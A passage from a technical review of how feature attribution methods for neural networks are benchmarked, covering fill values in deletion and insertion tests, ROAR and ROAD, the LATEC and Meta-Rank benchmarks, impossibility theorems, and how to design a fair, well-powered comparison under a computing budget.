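The deletion and insertion curves described earlier both need fill values. Deletion replaces the original features with them, one group at a time, while insertion starts with an input of only fill values. The score is the average output along the curve, so a low score is good for deletion and a high one for insertion. Top-k removal replaces only the $k$ highest-scoring features and records a single drop in output. Another variant deletes the lowest-scoring features first, and a good attribution then keeps the output high for as long as possible. In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) point out that this variant, run to the end, is the same test as insertion. Both keep the top-ranked features and fill in the rest.

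The effect of removing a feature depends on its fill value. For example, the product model $f = x_1 x_2$ outputs 6 at (3, 2). With fill values (2, 0), removing $x_1$ leaves 2 × 2 = 4, which lowers the output by 2, and removing $x_2$ leaves 3 × 0 = 0, which lowers it by 6. With fill values (0, 1), removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 6 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 3. The table gives the output at each step of both tests for each possible ranking.

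| Fill values | Top-ranked feature | Outputs during deletion | Outputs during insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | $x_1$ | 6, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 6 |
| (2, 0) | $x_2$ | 6, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 6 |
| (0, 1) | $x_1$ | 6, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 6 |
| (0, 1) | $x_2$ | 6, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 6 |

With fill values (2, 0), the attribution that ranks $x_2$ first scores better on both tests. Integrated gradients computes this attribution from the baseline (2, 0). With fill values (0, 1), the attribution from the baseline (0, 1) scores better on both. A benchmark that used either pair of fill values would therefore rate one of two correct calculations as the better explanation.

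The reversal can also occur in a model without a product. In the linear model $x_1 + x_2$ at (3, 2), a zero baseline gives scores of 3 and 2, but replacing each feature in turn with its fill value from (2, 0) lowers the output by 1 and 2. In any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, the drop in output from replacing a feature with its fill value equals its integrated gradients score from a baseline of the fill values. Integrated gradients therefore predicts the effect of every removal exactly with that baseline, but generally not with others.

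Attributions match the effects of removing features less closely in models that combine features. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), with zero as both baseline and fill value, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, although removing either feature lowers the output by 1. Using the same value for the baseline and the fill improves an attribution's score on average but doesn't guarantee a good one.

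### Tests of the coupling

In 2020, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared several baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs, with 500 samples per method. The test removed the top-scoring pixels either by setting them to the mean or by blurring them. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline also did well, and it equalled the leaders when the test removed pixels by blurring. The test used the same blur width as the baseline.

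This only hints at the coupling, since the article covers one network and two fill values. Sturmfels and colleagues wondered whether the noise baseline would do better if removed pixels were filled with noise, and whether the training baseline would do better if they were filled from another photograph, but they left both experiments to later work. They also worried that giving every method 500 samples was unfair, because averages over many baselines converge more slowly. That would have put the training-data and noise baselines at a disadvantage, which makes their good results more convincing.

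A second test in the article masked a box around each map's centre of mass. All the baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than a map of random noise, probably because photographers put the object in the middle.

Gevaert and colleagues compared three fill values more systematically: the dataset mean, random noise and a blurred copy of the image. They used 256 images from each of eight datasets. On ImageNet, deletion scores with a mean fill had a correlation of 0.85 with those from a random fill, but for insertion the correlation was only 0.54. They deleted at most 15% of the pixels, which leaves most of the photograph intact. If the insertion test also restored only a small share of the pixels, its images were mostly fill, which could explain the lower correlation.

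They conclude that different fill values mostly give redundant information, but that doesn't follow for a comparison of methods. They computed each correlation across images, one method at a time, and then averaged over the methods. On some photographs, the model's confidence collapses early whatever the fill value or attribution. Such photographs produce a high correlation even if switching the fill value reverses the order of two methods on every image. A benchmark designer needs the correlation between the rankings of methods under different fill values, which these figures don't give.

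Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared 40 ways of filling in removed pixels, from mean replacement to inpainting with diffusion models, and found that benchmarks with different fills gave contradictory rankings. They made the rankings consistent by running the deletion test in both orders and subtracting the average for highest-first from the average for lowest-first. This difference is essentially the same quantity as DiffID, the insertion-minus-deletion score that Kim and colleagues used when each of their three baselines produced a different order of methods.

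Subtraction helps because an unnatural fill lowers both curves, and the shared drop cancels. But it can't resolve a disagreement between fill values that correspond to different questions. In the product model, the attribution that ranks $x_2$ first has a total lowest-first output of 6 + 4 + 0 and a highest-first output of 6 + 0 + 0 with fill values (2, 0), a difference of +4. With (0, 1) its difference is −3, so the fill value still determines which attribution scores higher. Such reversals may be less common with photographs, since most fills for photographs are meant to represent the same idea of missing information.

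### Inputs the model has never seen

Even a matched fill value produces unfamiliar inputs. A photograph with a tenth of its pixels set to grey is unlike anything in the training data, and the model's confidence may fall because of the grey specks rather than the missing evidence. An attribution that scatters its top pixels widely could score well on deletion because it produces a more disruptive pattern. Users of integrated gradients can hardly reject unfamiliar inputs on principle, since that method also runs the model on unfamiliar blends of the input and baseline, but a low deletion score is still hard to interpret.

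#### Retraining

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests a network on the same kind of altered images it was trained on. The researcher computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top-scoring pixels in all of them, and trains a new network on the result. The more accuracy the new network loses compared with the original, the better the attribution. Much of the information can survive removal. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, a retrained ResNet-50 still reached about 64% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77% on intact photographs.

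ROAR takes a lot of computing. Testing 14 methods at five levels of removal requires training a single network 70 times. It also requires attributions for the training photographs, of which ImageNet has about 1.28 million. At the 0.48 seconds per map that Nishankar and colleagues recorded for integrated gradients, computing these attributions would take about a week for one method and one network.

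Retraining also shifts what ROAR measures, from which features a particular model uses to which features are informative in the data. The earlier model returned $x_1$ and ignored $x_2$, an exact copy. After ROAR removes $x_1$, the new network learns to use $x_2$ and loses no accuracy, so an attribution that correctly ranked $x_1$ first appears worthless. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their study because they wanted to know which features a particular model uses.

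They also note that the removed pixels may still be informative after retraining. If an attribution covers a cat exactly, replacing the cat with grey leaves a cat-shaped silhouette that a new network can learn to recognise.

#### Removal that is harder to detect

ROAD (RemOve And Debias), from Rong and colleagues (2022), tries to hide the silhouette without retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. When neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing values together. Rong and colleagues reported that ROAD needed up to 99% less computing than ROAR, and that removing pixels highest-first and lowest-first gave much more consistent rankings of the methods.

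That consistency was not found in a wider test. Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, used ROAD to rank eight attribution methods on two networks, each with its own dataset, in both orders of removal. No two of the four resulting rankings had a correlation above 0.8, even when only the order of removal differed. Four settings are few, but ROAD should have been most consistent between the two orders of removal.

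ROAD's fill also biases its scores. If an attribution's top pixels are scattered, each removed pixel has intact neighbours, and averaging them nearly restores the original. If the top pixels form one solid region, the fill can't recover the detail inside it. ROAD should therefore give better scores to methods that produce broad patches, for the same reason that a blurred baseline gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours.

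#### Known answers

Researchers can avoid fill values by building tasks where they know which parts of the input matter. Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects into photographs of scenes and trained networks to classify either the object or the scene. A pasted dog should matter more to the network that classifies objects. The test is relative, since the dog may still affect the scene network a little. It also requires a special dataset and newly trained networks, so the results may not carry over to the model being explained.

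An adversarial patch is a small printed pattern designed to change a network's prediction. Adding one to an ordinary photograph makes the correct attribution partly known, because if the prediction changes, the patch caused the change and an attribution should highlight it. Gevaert and colleagues measured how well the pixels each method ranked highest overlap the patch. Methods that mark broad regions tended to do best, but the measure assumes that every pixel of the patch matters equally. Patches also have strong contrast, so a method that only finds sharp edges could score well.

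Another test without a fill value replaces the trained weights with random ones and checks that the attribution changes. This catches methods that mostly reproduce the input. Gevaert and colleagues confirmed that guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive gradients, generally fails the test. They also found that XRAI, which scores whole regions, passes on handwritten digits but fails on several other datasets. Passing is only a minimum requirement, and a sound method can sometimes fail. Sturmfels and colleagues built a set of digits in which the brightness of scattered noise reveals the class. As a result, expected gradients gives matching maps for an accurate network and an untrained one.

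### LATEC and its winner

If each metric has its own bias, using many metrics should make a benchmark less dependent on any one of them. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues, takes this approach with LATEC, a 2024 benchmark of 17 methods and 20 metrics. LATEC covers images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (sets of points on an object's surface), with three datasets and three networks for each. It has 7,560 combinations of method, metric, network and dataset.

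For each combination, they took the median score over 50 inputs. They then averaged these medians over networks and datasets and ranked the methods separately for each metric. Eleven of the metrics concern faithfulness, six concern robustness to small changes in the input, and three measure how concentrated the attribution scores are.

The faithfulness metrics often disagreed. Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks a method received from different metrics varied less than random ranks would. On images, the ranks passed this test in 44% of cases on average. The ranks for expected gradients passed with every network and dataset, while those for occlusion never passed.

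Metrics rank methods differently partly because a metric can resemble a method. Region perturbation removes whole patches of an image, much as occlusion does, and ranks occlusion 3rd. Pixel flipping and deletion, which remove pixels in small groups, rank it 16th and 15th. Klein and colleagues explain the difference by this resemblance. It surely contributes, but it isn't the whole explanation, because two metrics that compare attribution scores with the effects of changing 224 pixels at a time also rank occlusion 2nd and 3rd.

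Klein and colleagues recommend expected gradients as a first choice. On images, its average faithfulness rank was 5.9, second to DeepSHAP's 4.8, and its robustness rank of 4.2 was the best. On point clouds, it ranked in the middle on both. On images, it came last on all three measures of concentration, though the researchers distrust those results because the measures treat each pixel separately and penalise maps that mark a compact region.

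#### Do the fill values favour expected gradients?

A fill that matches expected gradients would use pixels from other training images, but LATEC lists no such fill. The table gives the image ranks, out of 17, on the eight metrics with a stated fill.

| Metric | Fill | Expected gradients | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Black | 6 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
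| Faithfulness estimate | Black | 2 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Pixel flipping | Black | 4 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Uniform noise | 2 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Region perturbation | Uniform noise | 8 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Insertion | Blurred image | 1 | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| IROF | Mean | 9 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| ROAD | Neighbours plus noise | 7 | 12 | 4 | 8 |

Expected gradients does well with black, noisy and blurred fills, so its lead doesn't seem to come from a baseline that matches one particular fill. Averaging over varied baselines may give it scores that suit many fills moderately well, which would help a user who has no particular comparison in mind. DeepSHAP also averages over reference examples, and it ranks first in faithfulness, which is consistent with this explanation.

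Klein and colleagues used a baseline of 0 for integrated gradients. They normalised their aerial photographs but not their retina scans, so 0 meant roughly the average colour for the photographs and black for the scans. A black fill therefore matched the baseline on the scans but not on the photographs. IROF, which fills whole segments with the mean, is one of the tests where integrated gradients scores better than expected gradients. This result is consistent with the coupling, but it is weak evidence because IROF also differs from the other tests in removing segments instead of pixels.

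The ROAD ranks are a clearer sign that fill values matter. The top six methods all build their maps from attention or a late layer, so they tend to mark broad regions. Integrated gradients is 12th, input times gradient 15th and LRP 16th. An interpolated fill should produce this preference for solid patches. On deletion, integrated gradients comes first and the three Grad-CAM variants come 12th to 14th, but the list of settings omits the fill value used for deletion.

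A direct check would take fairly little compute, because Klein and colleagues released their maps. Scoring the 6,750 image maps behind the rankings with deletion in groups of 50 pixels takes about seven million forward passes per fill value, or nine hours at 5 milliseconds per pass. Repeating the scoring with black, blurred and training-image fills would show whether each fill favours the matching baseline.

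#### Settings chosen by eye

The methods' own settings are a larger worry than the fill values. Klein and colleagues tuned those settings by looking at maps for five examples per dataset, to avoid fitting the methods to the metrics. The aim is sensible, but people tend to prefer maps that trace the object, whether or not the network relies on it.

The settings also gave some methods very little computing. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a regression, each had ten altered copies per explanation. The software grouped pixels into 16-by-16 blocks, so a 224-by-224 photograph has 196 blocks to score, and ten outputs can't determine 196 coefficients. These two methods had the worst average ranks on images for both faithfulness and robustness, and Klein and colleagues advise against them for high-dimensional inputs. The test would have to be repeated with far more copies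 to support that advice. Expected gradients had 40 draws and integrated gradients had 30 steps, so they used similar amounts of computing, though they may not have been similarly accurate.

Klein and colleagues say that an ablation on the top five methods confirms that reasonable settings don't affect the rankings. But the experiment covers only three methods, expected gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, with three settings each on ImageNet. It tests whether the metric scores differ significantly between settings and doesn't recompute the ranks. Most differences were not significant, but the test may have been too weak to detect them. However, adding more noise to the samples in expected gradients significantly raised its scores for robustness, the criterion on which it won.

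### Why the benchmarks disagree

LATEC's rankings were similar across datasets and networks, with exceptions such as Grad-CAM and LRP. Duan and colleagues found the opposite in Meta-Rank, another benchmark from 2024. They tested eight methods on 13 network-dataset pairs, deleting pixels in both orders, which gives 26 test cases. They counted a correlation above 0.8 between the rankings from two cases as strong. The correlation was strong in 2 of 18 comparisons where only the network changed, 5 of 18 where only the dataset changed, and none of the nine where only the order of removal changed.

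The threshold is fairly strict for eight methods. If one method drops from first to fifth and the four below it each move up a place, the correlation falls to 0.76. But each network seems to have its own stable ranking, so the disagreement doesn't look like noise. When Duan and colleagues ranked the methods at several points during the training of one network, the order hardly changed.

Averaging probably explains most of the conflict with LATEC. Klein and colleagues combined 11 faithfulness metrics before comparing datasets, while Duan and colleagues compared single tests. If metrics disagree, averaging them moves most methods towards the middle of the ranking, which makes rankings look similar across datasets. The 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues also found that rankings transferred poorly between networks, though its faithfulness correlation could not separate 11 methods at all.

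To combine its cases, Meta-Rank instead counts how often one method in each pair beats the other and takes the log-odds. A method that wins 20 of 26 cases gets $\ln(20/6) \approx 1.2$ against its opponent. The benchmark then finds one score per method so that the differences between scores fit these log-odds.

Input times gradient came first with 2.32, followed by integrated gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. Saliency had −0.05 and LRP −0.22. The gap between the first two implies that input times gradient would beat integrated gradients in about 56% of cases, or 15 out of 26, so their order means little. Meta-Rank did not test expected gradients, LATEC's winner, so it can't confirm or contradict that result. The two benchmarks mostly agree on the methods they share. In LATEC's image tests, input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also ranked ahead of saliency and LRP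 on faithfulness, with nearly equal ranks.

Those three methods all multiply by the distance from a reference, which is often zero, and many deletion tests also set removed pixels to zero. A pixel already near zero therefore gets a low score and changes little when removed. This match may account for part of the three methods' shared lead over saliency. Measuring how much would require a deletion test with several fill values.

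Gevaert and colleagues also found strong differences between datasets when they compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, which averages over baselines and takes more computing. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60% to 80% of the images for most metrics. On CIFAR-10 the two were much closer, and on handwritten digits DeepLIFT scored better on most images for almost every metric. So averaging over baselines can justify the extra computation on one dataset but not on another, even with the same metrics.

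Gevaert and colleagues also reported that deleting pixels highest-first and lowest-first gives largely redundant scores, whereas Duan and colleagues found no strong agreement between the two orders. Both can be right, because Gevaert and colleagues again compared images while Duan and colleagues compared methods, and only the comparison of methods is relevant to which method a benchmark ranks first.

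### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better metrics can't remove one limit on what the scores mean. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves results about methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients, expected gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model.

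Suppose two models each have a single feature $x$, with input 2 and baseline 0. Model A is $x/2$, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. Model B rises from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 1 at $x = 2$. By completeness, the feature scores 1 in both models. But a small increase in $x$ at the input raises the output of A and lowers the output of B, so the score doesn't indicate which way the output will move.

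This extends to larger models because integrated gradients is linear. Subtracting A from B gives a bump that is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so integrated gradients gives it a score of 0. Adding this bump to any model, as a function of one feature, leaves all the scores unchanged but lowers the feature's slope at the input by 1.5. A larger or upside-down bump can produce any slope there. With several baselines, the bump's values at the baselines only have to average 0.

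Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a test between two claims about how the model behaves near the input. They show that for a sufficiently rich class of models, such as neural networks, no test based on the scores can do better than guessing in the worst case. In that case, the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present and the chance of rejecting it when it is absent add up to at most 1, the same total as a coin toss. The result covers practical tasks such as telling a patient which measurement to change, or checking whether a model ignores a feature it should ignore.

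In both models above, the score of 1 correctly gives the change in output from the baseline to the input, so the theorems don't show that the scores are wrong. The worst case occurs only when a model bends between the baseline and the input, and some trained networks may bend very little there, so the theorems don't show that attributions from a particular network are useless either. In a linear model, the score divided by the distance is the slope, so the inference is safe. The theorems don't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete. It gives the correct local slopes, 1/2 for A and −1 for B, but would miss what the model does further back along the line.

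The same example shows why a correct attribution can fail a removal test. If the fill value is 0, the same as the baseline, removing the feature lowers the output by 1 in both models, which agrees with the score. If the fill value is 1, removal lowers the output of A by 0.5 but raises the output of B by 1. The score is still 1 in both cases, and adding more steps will not make it predict the second result.

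Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model on inputs with the relevant changes. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient's predicted risk would fall if her blood sugar were 10% lower can enter the lower value and run the model again, which takes one forward pass and needs no baseline.

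## Designing and reporting a large comparison

Anyone who compares many attribution methods has to choose the methods, inputs and settings as well as a baseline and a fill value, usually with less computing than they would like. Each choice leaves out some explanations, and readers can rarely tell from a results table what is missing.

### How explanations get left out

Researchers usually drop the slowest methods first. Nishankar and colleagues left occlusion, RISE and LIME out of their stricter localisation test for this reason, and Zhang and Wang ruled out integrated gradients for the attention heads of large language models. Researchers can also keep a slow method but measure it only partly. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) measured how much the maps from four methods change when a photograph is rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed or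 made noisy. They mark LIME's scores on two of the three datasets as estimates in the text but not in the results table.

Researchers also save computing by using fewer inputs. In *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rank features by how consistently each one moves with the model's output across a dataset. They compute the ranking using 20% to 40% of the rows, then compare it with the ranking from all the rows by rank correlations and the overlap among the top eight features.

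This check is worth doing, but it makes the subset look more reliable than it is, because the same rows also count towards the full ranking. If every feature has the same true score, both rankings are just noise. Yet when the scores are averages over rows, a subset with a fraction $f$ of the rows will still have a correlation of about $\sqrt{f}$ with the full set, which is 0.45 for 20% of the rows and 0.63 for 40%. Comparing two subsets with no rows in common avoids the problem, because their expected correlation is 0 when there is only noise.

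A filter on the results can shrink the sample too. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar score a photograph only if the model predicts the same class before and after the image is changed. That is a good rule, since an explanation should change when the prediction does. But few photographs pass it, and the reported numbers conflict. They give average retention on ImageNet as 63%, yet the highest rates they report for the five changes, on any network and dataset, average only 41%. They give the smallest group as 553 photographs, but no more than 0.6% of photographs, or 240 out of 40,000, ever passed when the image was shifted. It is therefore unclear how many photographs each average includes.

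It is easy to keep software defaults without noticing their effect. The same benchmark used a zero baseline for both integrated gradients and GradientSHAP. With only one baseline, GradientSHAP is essentially integrated gradients computed at random positions on the line, so the two should have similar stability scores, as they did on ImageNet (0.457 and 0.429, against 0.722 for Grad-CAM). The result is not evidence about GradientSHAP with baselines from the training data, which is how most people would want to use it. For the COCO photographs, the researchers gave each network a new final layer for 80 classes and did no fine-tuning, so those maps apparently explain outputs that the networks never learned.

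Finally, a researcher may try several settings and emphasize one. Kim and colleagues tested three baselines and published the results for all of them, but their main comparison used black, which gave their own method its largest lead. Huang and Chan tuned their own method but left most of its competitors at their defaults. Neither case suggests bad faith, since black is the usual baseline and researchers know how to tune a method they invented.

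### When methods disagree

Practitioners also choose among explanations, because different methods often give different answers for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most considered explanations to disagree if the top features, their order or their signs differed. All but one thought that score sizes weren't comparable between methods.

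The researchers then compared six methods on tables, news articles and photographs. Four of their six measures compare the top $k$ features. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement is the share that also have the same position, and the other two of these four also compare signs. On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants with seven features each, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations for several defendants.

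The agreement figures need a comparison with chance. With seven features and $k = 5$, two random rankings share 71% of their top features on average (5/7) and always share at least 60%. High feature agreement on COMPAS is therefore weak evidence that the methods agree beyond chance. Random rankings put the same feature in a given position one time in seven, and less often when there are more features. This lower chance agreement may partly explain why the methods disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features, as Krishna and colleagues suggest.

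Much of the disagreement also arose because the methods measure different things. Integrated gradients and input times gradient multiply by the distance from a reference, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad don't. On the tables, the methods within each pair agreed strongly, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The size of the features mattered too. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole segments of a photograph, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

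In a separate study, 25 people saw pairs of explanations from the COMPAS model and said which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the times it was offered and input times gradient 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying because an explanation that reveals a fault in the model will often look wrong at first.

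Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of the 14 participants who had met disagreements at work either used an arbitrary rule or did not know how to resolve them. Seven had personal rules, five had no method and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, but it is decent evidence that there was no common practice in 2022. Šarčević and Frid found similar disagreement in a 2026 study of EEG recordings, where integrated gradients agreed closely with Grad-CAM but much less with DeepSHAP.

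Sarpong and Commey propose a better way to handle a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same kind of feature.
2. Compare their baselines and what each method puts in place of an absent feature.
3. Rerun each method with far more steps or samples, to see how much of the difference is numerical error.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three checks don't account for it.

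### The advantage of trying several baselines

Showing the best of several results creates a lead even between equally good methods. Suppose methods A and B have the same average score, and each one's score varies from baseline to baseline with a standard deviation of $s$. A researcher tries five baselines for A and reports the best, but tries only one for B. If the scores follow a normal distribution and are independent, A's expected lead is

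$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z_1, \dots, z_5)\big]\, s \approx 1.16\,s$$

where each $z$ is a standard normal variable. A also looks better in five cases out of six, because the highest of six equally good results belongs to A unless it happens to be B's only one.

| Baselines tried for A | Expected lead | Chance that A looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 s | 67% |
| 3 | 0.85 s | 75% |
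| 5 | 1.16 s | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 s | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 s | 95% |

Kim and colleagues' scores for plain integrated gradients with three baselines have a standard deviation of about 0.08, so choosing the best of five baselines would give an expected lead of 0.09. The top two methods in that study were about 0.01 apart with either the mean or the blurred baseline. Three baselines are too few to estimate $s$ well, but the selection effect could be much larger than the differences researchers want to measure.

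Using more photographs doesn't reduce this lead, because $s$ describes how the average score changes with the baseline. A confidence interval calculated from the photographs for the chosen baseline doesn't account for the lead either. Choosing the baseline on one set of photographs and testing on another removes only the part of the lead that comes from luck. If a blurred baseline really scores higher, it will also score higher on the new photographs, and B still won't have been tested with it. The fair solution is to try the same baselines for both methods and report all the results.

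The effect grows when researchers also choose among metrics and fill values. Five baselines, three fill values and two metrics make 30 combinations, and the best of 30 independent results is about two standard deviations above the average. Results from real combinations are correlated, so the gap would be smaller, but rarely zero.

### Searching for a wanted explanation

A user can also try several baselines and select the explanation they prefer. Suppose a user hopes to see blood pressure among the top three features, and each baseline has a 20% chance of putting it there. If the results are independent, the probability that at least one of five baselines does so is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%.

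*X Hacking* (2024) studies the same kind of search, but over models instead of baselines. Software that builds models automatically can train many with similar accuracy but different SHAP explanations, and a researcher could publish the one with the most convenient explanation. An experiment on familiar public datasets targeted the most important feature in a standard random forest, a model made of many decision trees. The search found several models that reversed the relation between this feature's value and its SHAP score. The search doesn't always work, because some features keep their role in nearly every model, a suitable model may take too long to find, and it can be hard to say which models a researcher could defend choosing.

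Someone could also choose the background data for SHAP to make a feature look less important. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.10 to an applicant's predicted risk if they live in a certain district, and 20% of all applicants live there. If the background data represent all applicants, a resident's score for the district is 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08. If 80% of the background records come from the district, the score falls to 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02. Every record is real and the scores still satisfy completeness, so checking those two properties would not reveal the problem.

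Even random sampling leaves some room to choose a favourable background. With 50 background records, the number used in *X Hacking*, the share from the district has a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points across draws. Someone who tried 20 seeds and kept the most favourable one would lower the score from 0.08 to about 0.07. With 1,000 records, the same search would barely change the score. An auditor can detect both kinds of selection by comparing the background with the full data and recomputing the scores on a fresh sample.

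Sarpong and Commey also describe deliberate attacks. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can train a model that discriminates on real data but gets harmless explanations from LIME and KernelSHAP. This works because both methods run the model on unnatural mixtures of values, where it can behave differently. Other researchers made barely noticeable changes to images that kept the prediction the same but greatly changed the attribution map. These attacks are probably less common than picking the nicest of five explanations, which requires neither intent nor technical effort.

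### Three ways to make a comparison fair

A comparison can be unfair even when every method gets the same number of samples. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 samples for every baseline, although averages over many baselines converge more slowly than scores from a single one. Its results therefore reflect both the quality of a baseline and how quickly its scores converge.

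Researchers commonly decide how much computing each method gets by running it at its default settings, giving every method the same number of passes or the same time, or running each one until its scores stop changing. This choice can change which method scores higher. Suppose, as an invented example, that integrated gradients with $n$ gradients gets a faithfulness score of $0.36 - 0.5/n$, and expected gradients gets $0.40 - 4/n$. Expected gradients scores higher when $n$ is large but lower when $n$ is small.

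| Rule | Integrated gradients | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults (50 steps, 20 draws) | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Equal passes, 50 gradients each | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Equal passes, 500 gradients each | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Run to convergence | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Default settings are right for finding out what a typical user will get. They are a poor basis for claims about the methods themselves, because they favour methods whose software comes with generous settings and because the ranking can change with the next release of a library.

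Giving every method the same number of passes is the right comparison for deciding how to use a fixed amount of computing. It favours methods that converge quickly, and which method ranks first can depend on the number of passes, as it does in the table. Giving every method the same running time also favours methods that run well in batches, which puts Guided Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage.

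Running each method until its scores converge is the right way to find out which is best when computing is no obstacle. It favours slow methods, since their running time doesn't count against them. For their tabular data, Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores hardly changed, and ended up with 3,000 altered copies for LIME and 1,500 steps for integrated gradients. For KernelSHAP on COMPAS, they ran all 128 subsets of the seven features. The disagreements they found between methods are therefore unlikely to come from too few samples. However, scores can stop changing before they are right, as in the earlier case where five and ten steps both missed the only rising stretch of a function. Researchers should also check completeness for methods that satisfy it.

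The best solution is to run each method at several budgets and plot its score against the number of passes. Readers can then compare the methods at each budget and see where each one levels off. Researchers can also mark the default settings on the curves. The curves take more computing, but researchers can draw them from a small sample of inputs.

### A design for ten million passes

Suppose a researcher wants to compare methods on four image classifiers with 2,000 photographs each, and has ten million passes to spend. At 5 milliseconds per pass, that is about 14 hours. A gradient counts as two passes, one forward and one backward. The plan includes eight maps per photograph:

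| Maps | Passes per photograph |
|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps from each of three baselines | 600 |
| Expected gradients, 250 draws | 500 |
| Occlusion, 729 patch positions | 729 |
| RISE, 4,000 masks | 4,000 |

The researcher scores each map by deletion in both orders, with 20 stages per order and three fill values, which takes 120 passes. Running and scoring everything on all the photographs would take 54 million passes, so most of the methods can't run on the full set. The following plan fits the budget:

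| Stage | Photographs per network | What runs | Passes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 25 | The six slower maps, at planned settings and with twice the passes | 1.9 million |
| Cheap pass | 2,000 | Input times gradient and Grad-CAM | 2.0 million |
| Random subset | 200 | The six slower maps and two control maps | 5.4 million |
| New seeds | 35 | Expected gradients and RISE again | 0.7 million |

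#### The pilot

The pilot uses photographs from outside the main set and doubles the number of passes to check whether the planned settings are accurate enough. If expected gradients scores 0.03 higher with 500 draws than with the planned 250, a difference of 0.02 between methods at 250 would mean little. The researcher then has to increase the draws or accept that the result applies only to 250 draws.

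The pilot also shows how much the difference between two methods varies from photograph to photograph. If $d$ is the standard deviation of these differences and $\delta$ is the smallest average difference worth finding, the number of photographs needed is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,d}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With $d = 0.20$ and $\delta = 0.04$, the result is 196, so the subset has 200 photographs. After the pilot, the researcher should write down the baselines, fill values, metrics and main comparisons before running anything else.

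#### What the subset costs in power

The standard error of an average difference is $d/\sqrt{n}$, so cutting the photographs from 2,000 to 200 makes it about three times larger. The effect on a small difference is severe:

| Photographs | Difference found 80% of the time | Chance of finding a true difference of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.079 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.040 | 29% |
| 500 | 0.025 | 61% |
| 2,000 | 0.013 | 99% |

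With 200 photographs, the researcher will usually miss a true difference of 0.02. When they do detect it, they will overestimate it, because only an observed difference of at least 0.028 counts as significant. A nonsignificant difference between occlusion and Grad-CAM on this subset would therefore be weak evidence that occlusion isn't worth its computing time.

Testing many pairs of maps makes small differences even harder to detect. Eight maps form 28 pairs, and with a 5% threshold for each, one or two would look different by chance. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 28, the next with 5% divided by 27, and so on. Under the strictest of these thresholds, a test on 200 photographs can reliably detect only differences of about 0.056 or more. Naming two or three main comparisons in advance avoids most of this loss of sensitivity.

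All the methods should run on the same 200 photographs. Some photographs are hard for every method, and subtracting two methods' scores on the same photograph removes that shared difficulty. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, using a separate sample for each method would require about three times as many photographs per method for the same accuracy. The researcher should therefore compare occlusion with Grad-CAM's scores on those 200 photographs, not with its average over all 2,000. The full set helps only with comparisons between the two methods that need little computation.

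RISE takes about 60% of the computing for the subset. If 2,000 masks give nearly the same scores as 4,000 in the pilot, halving the masks would free enough computing for about 80 more photographs per network.

#### Baselines, fill values and controls

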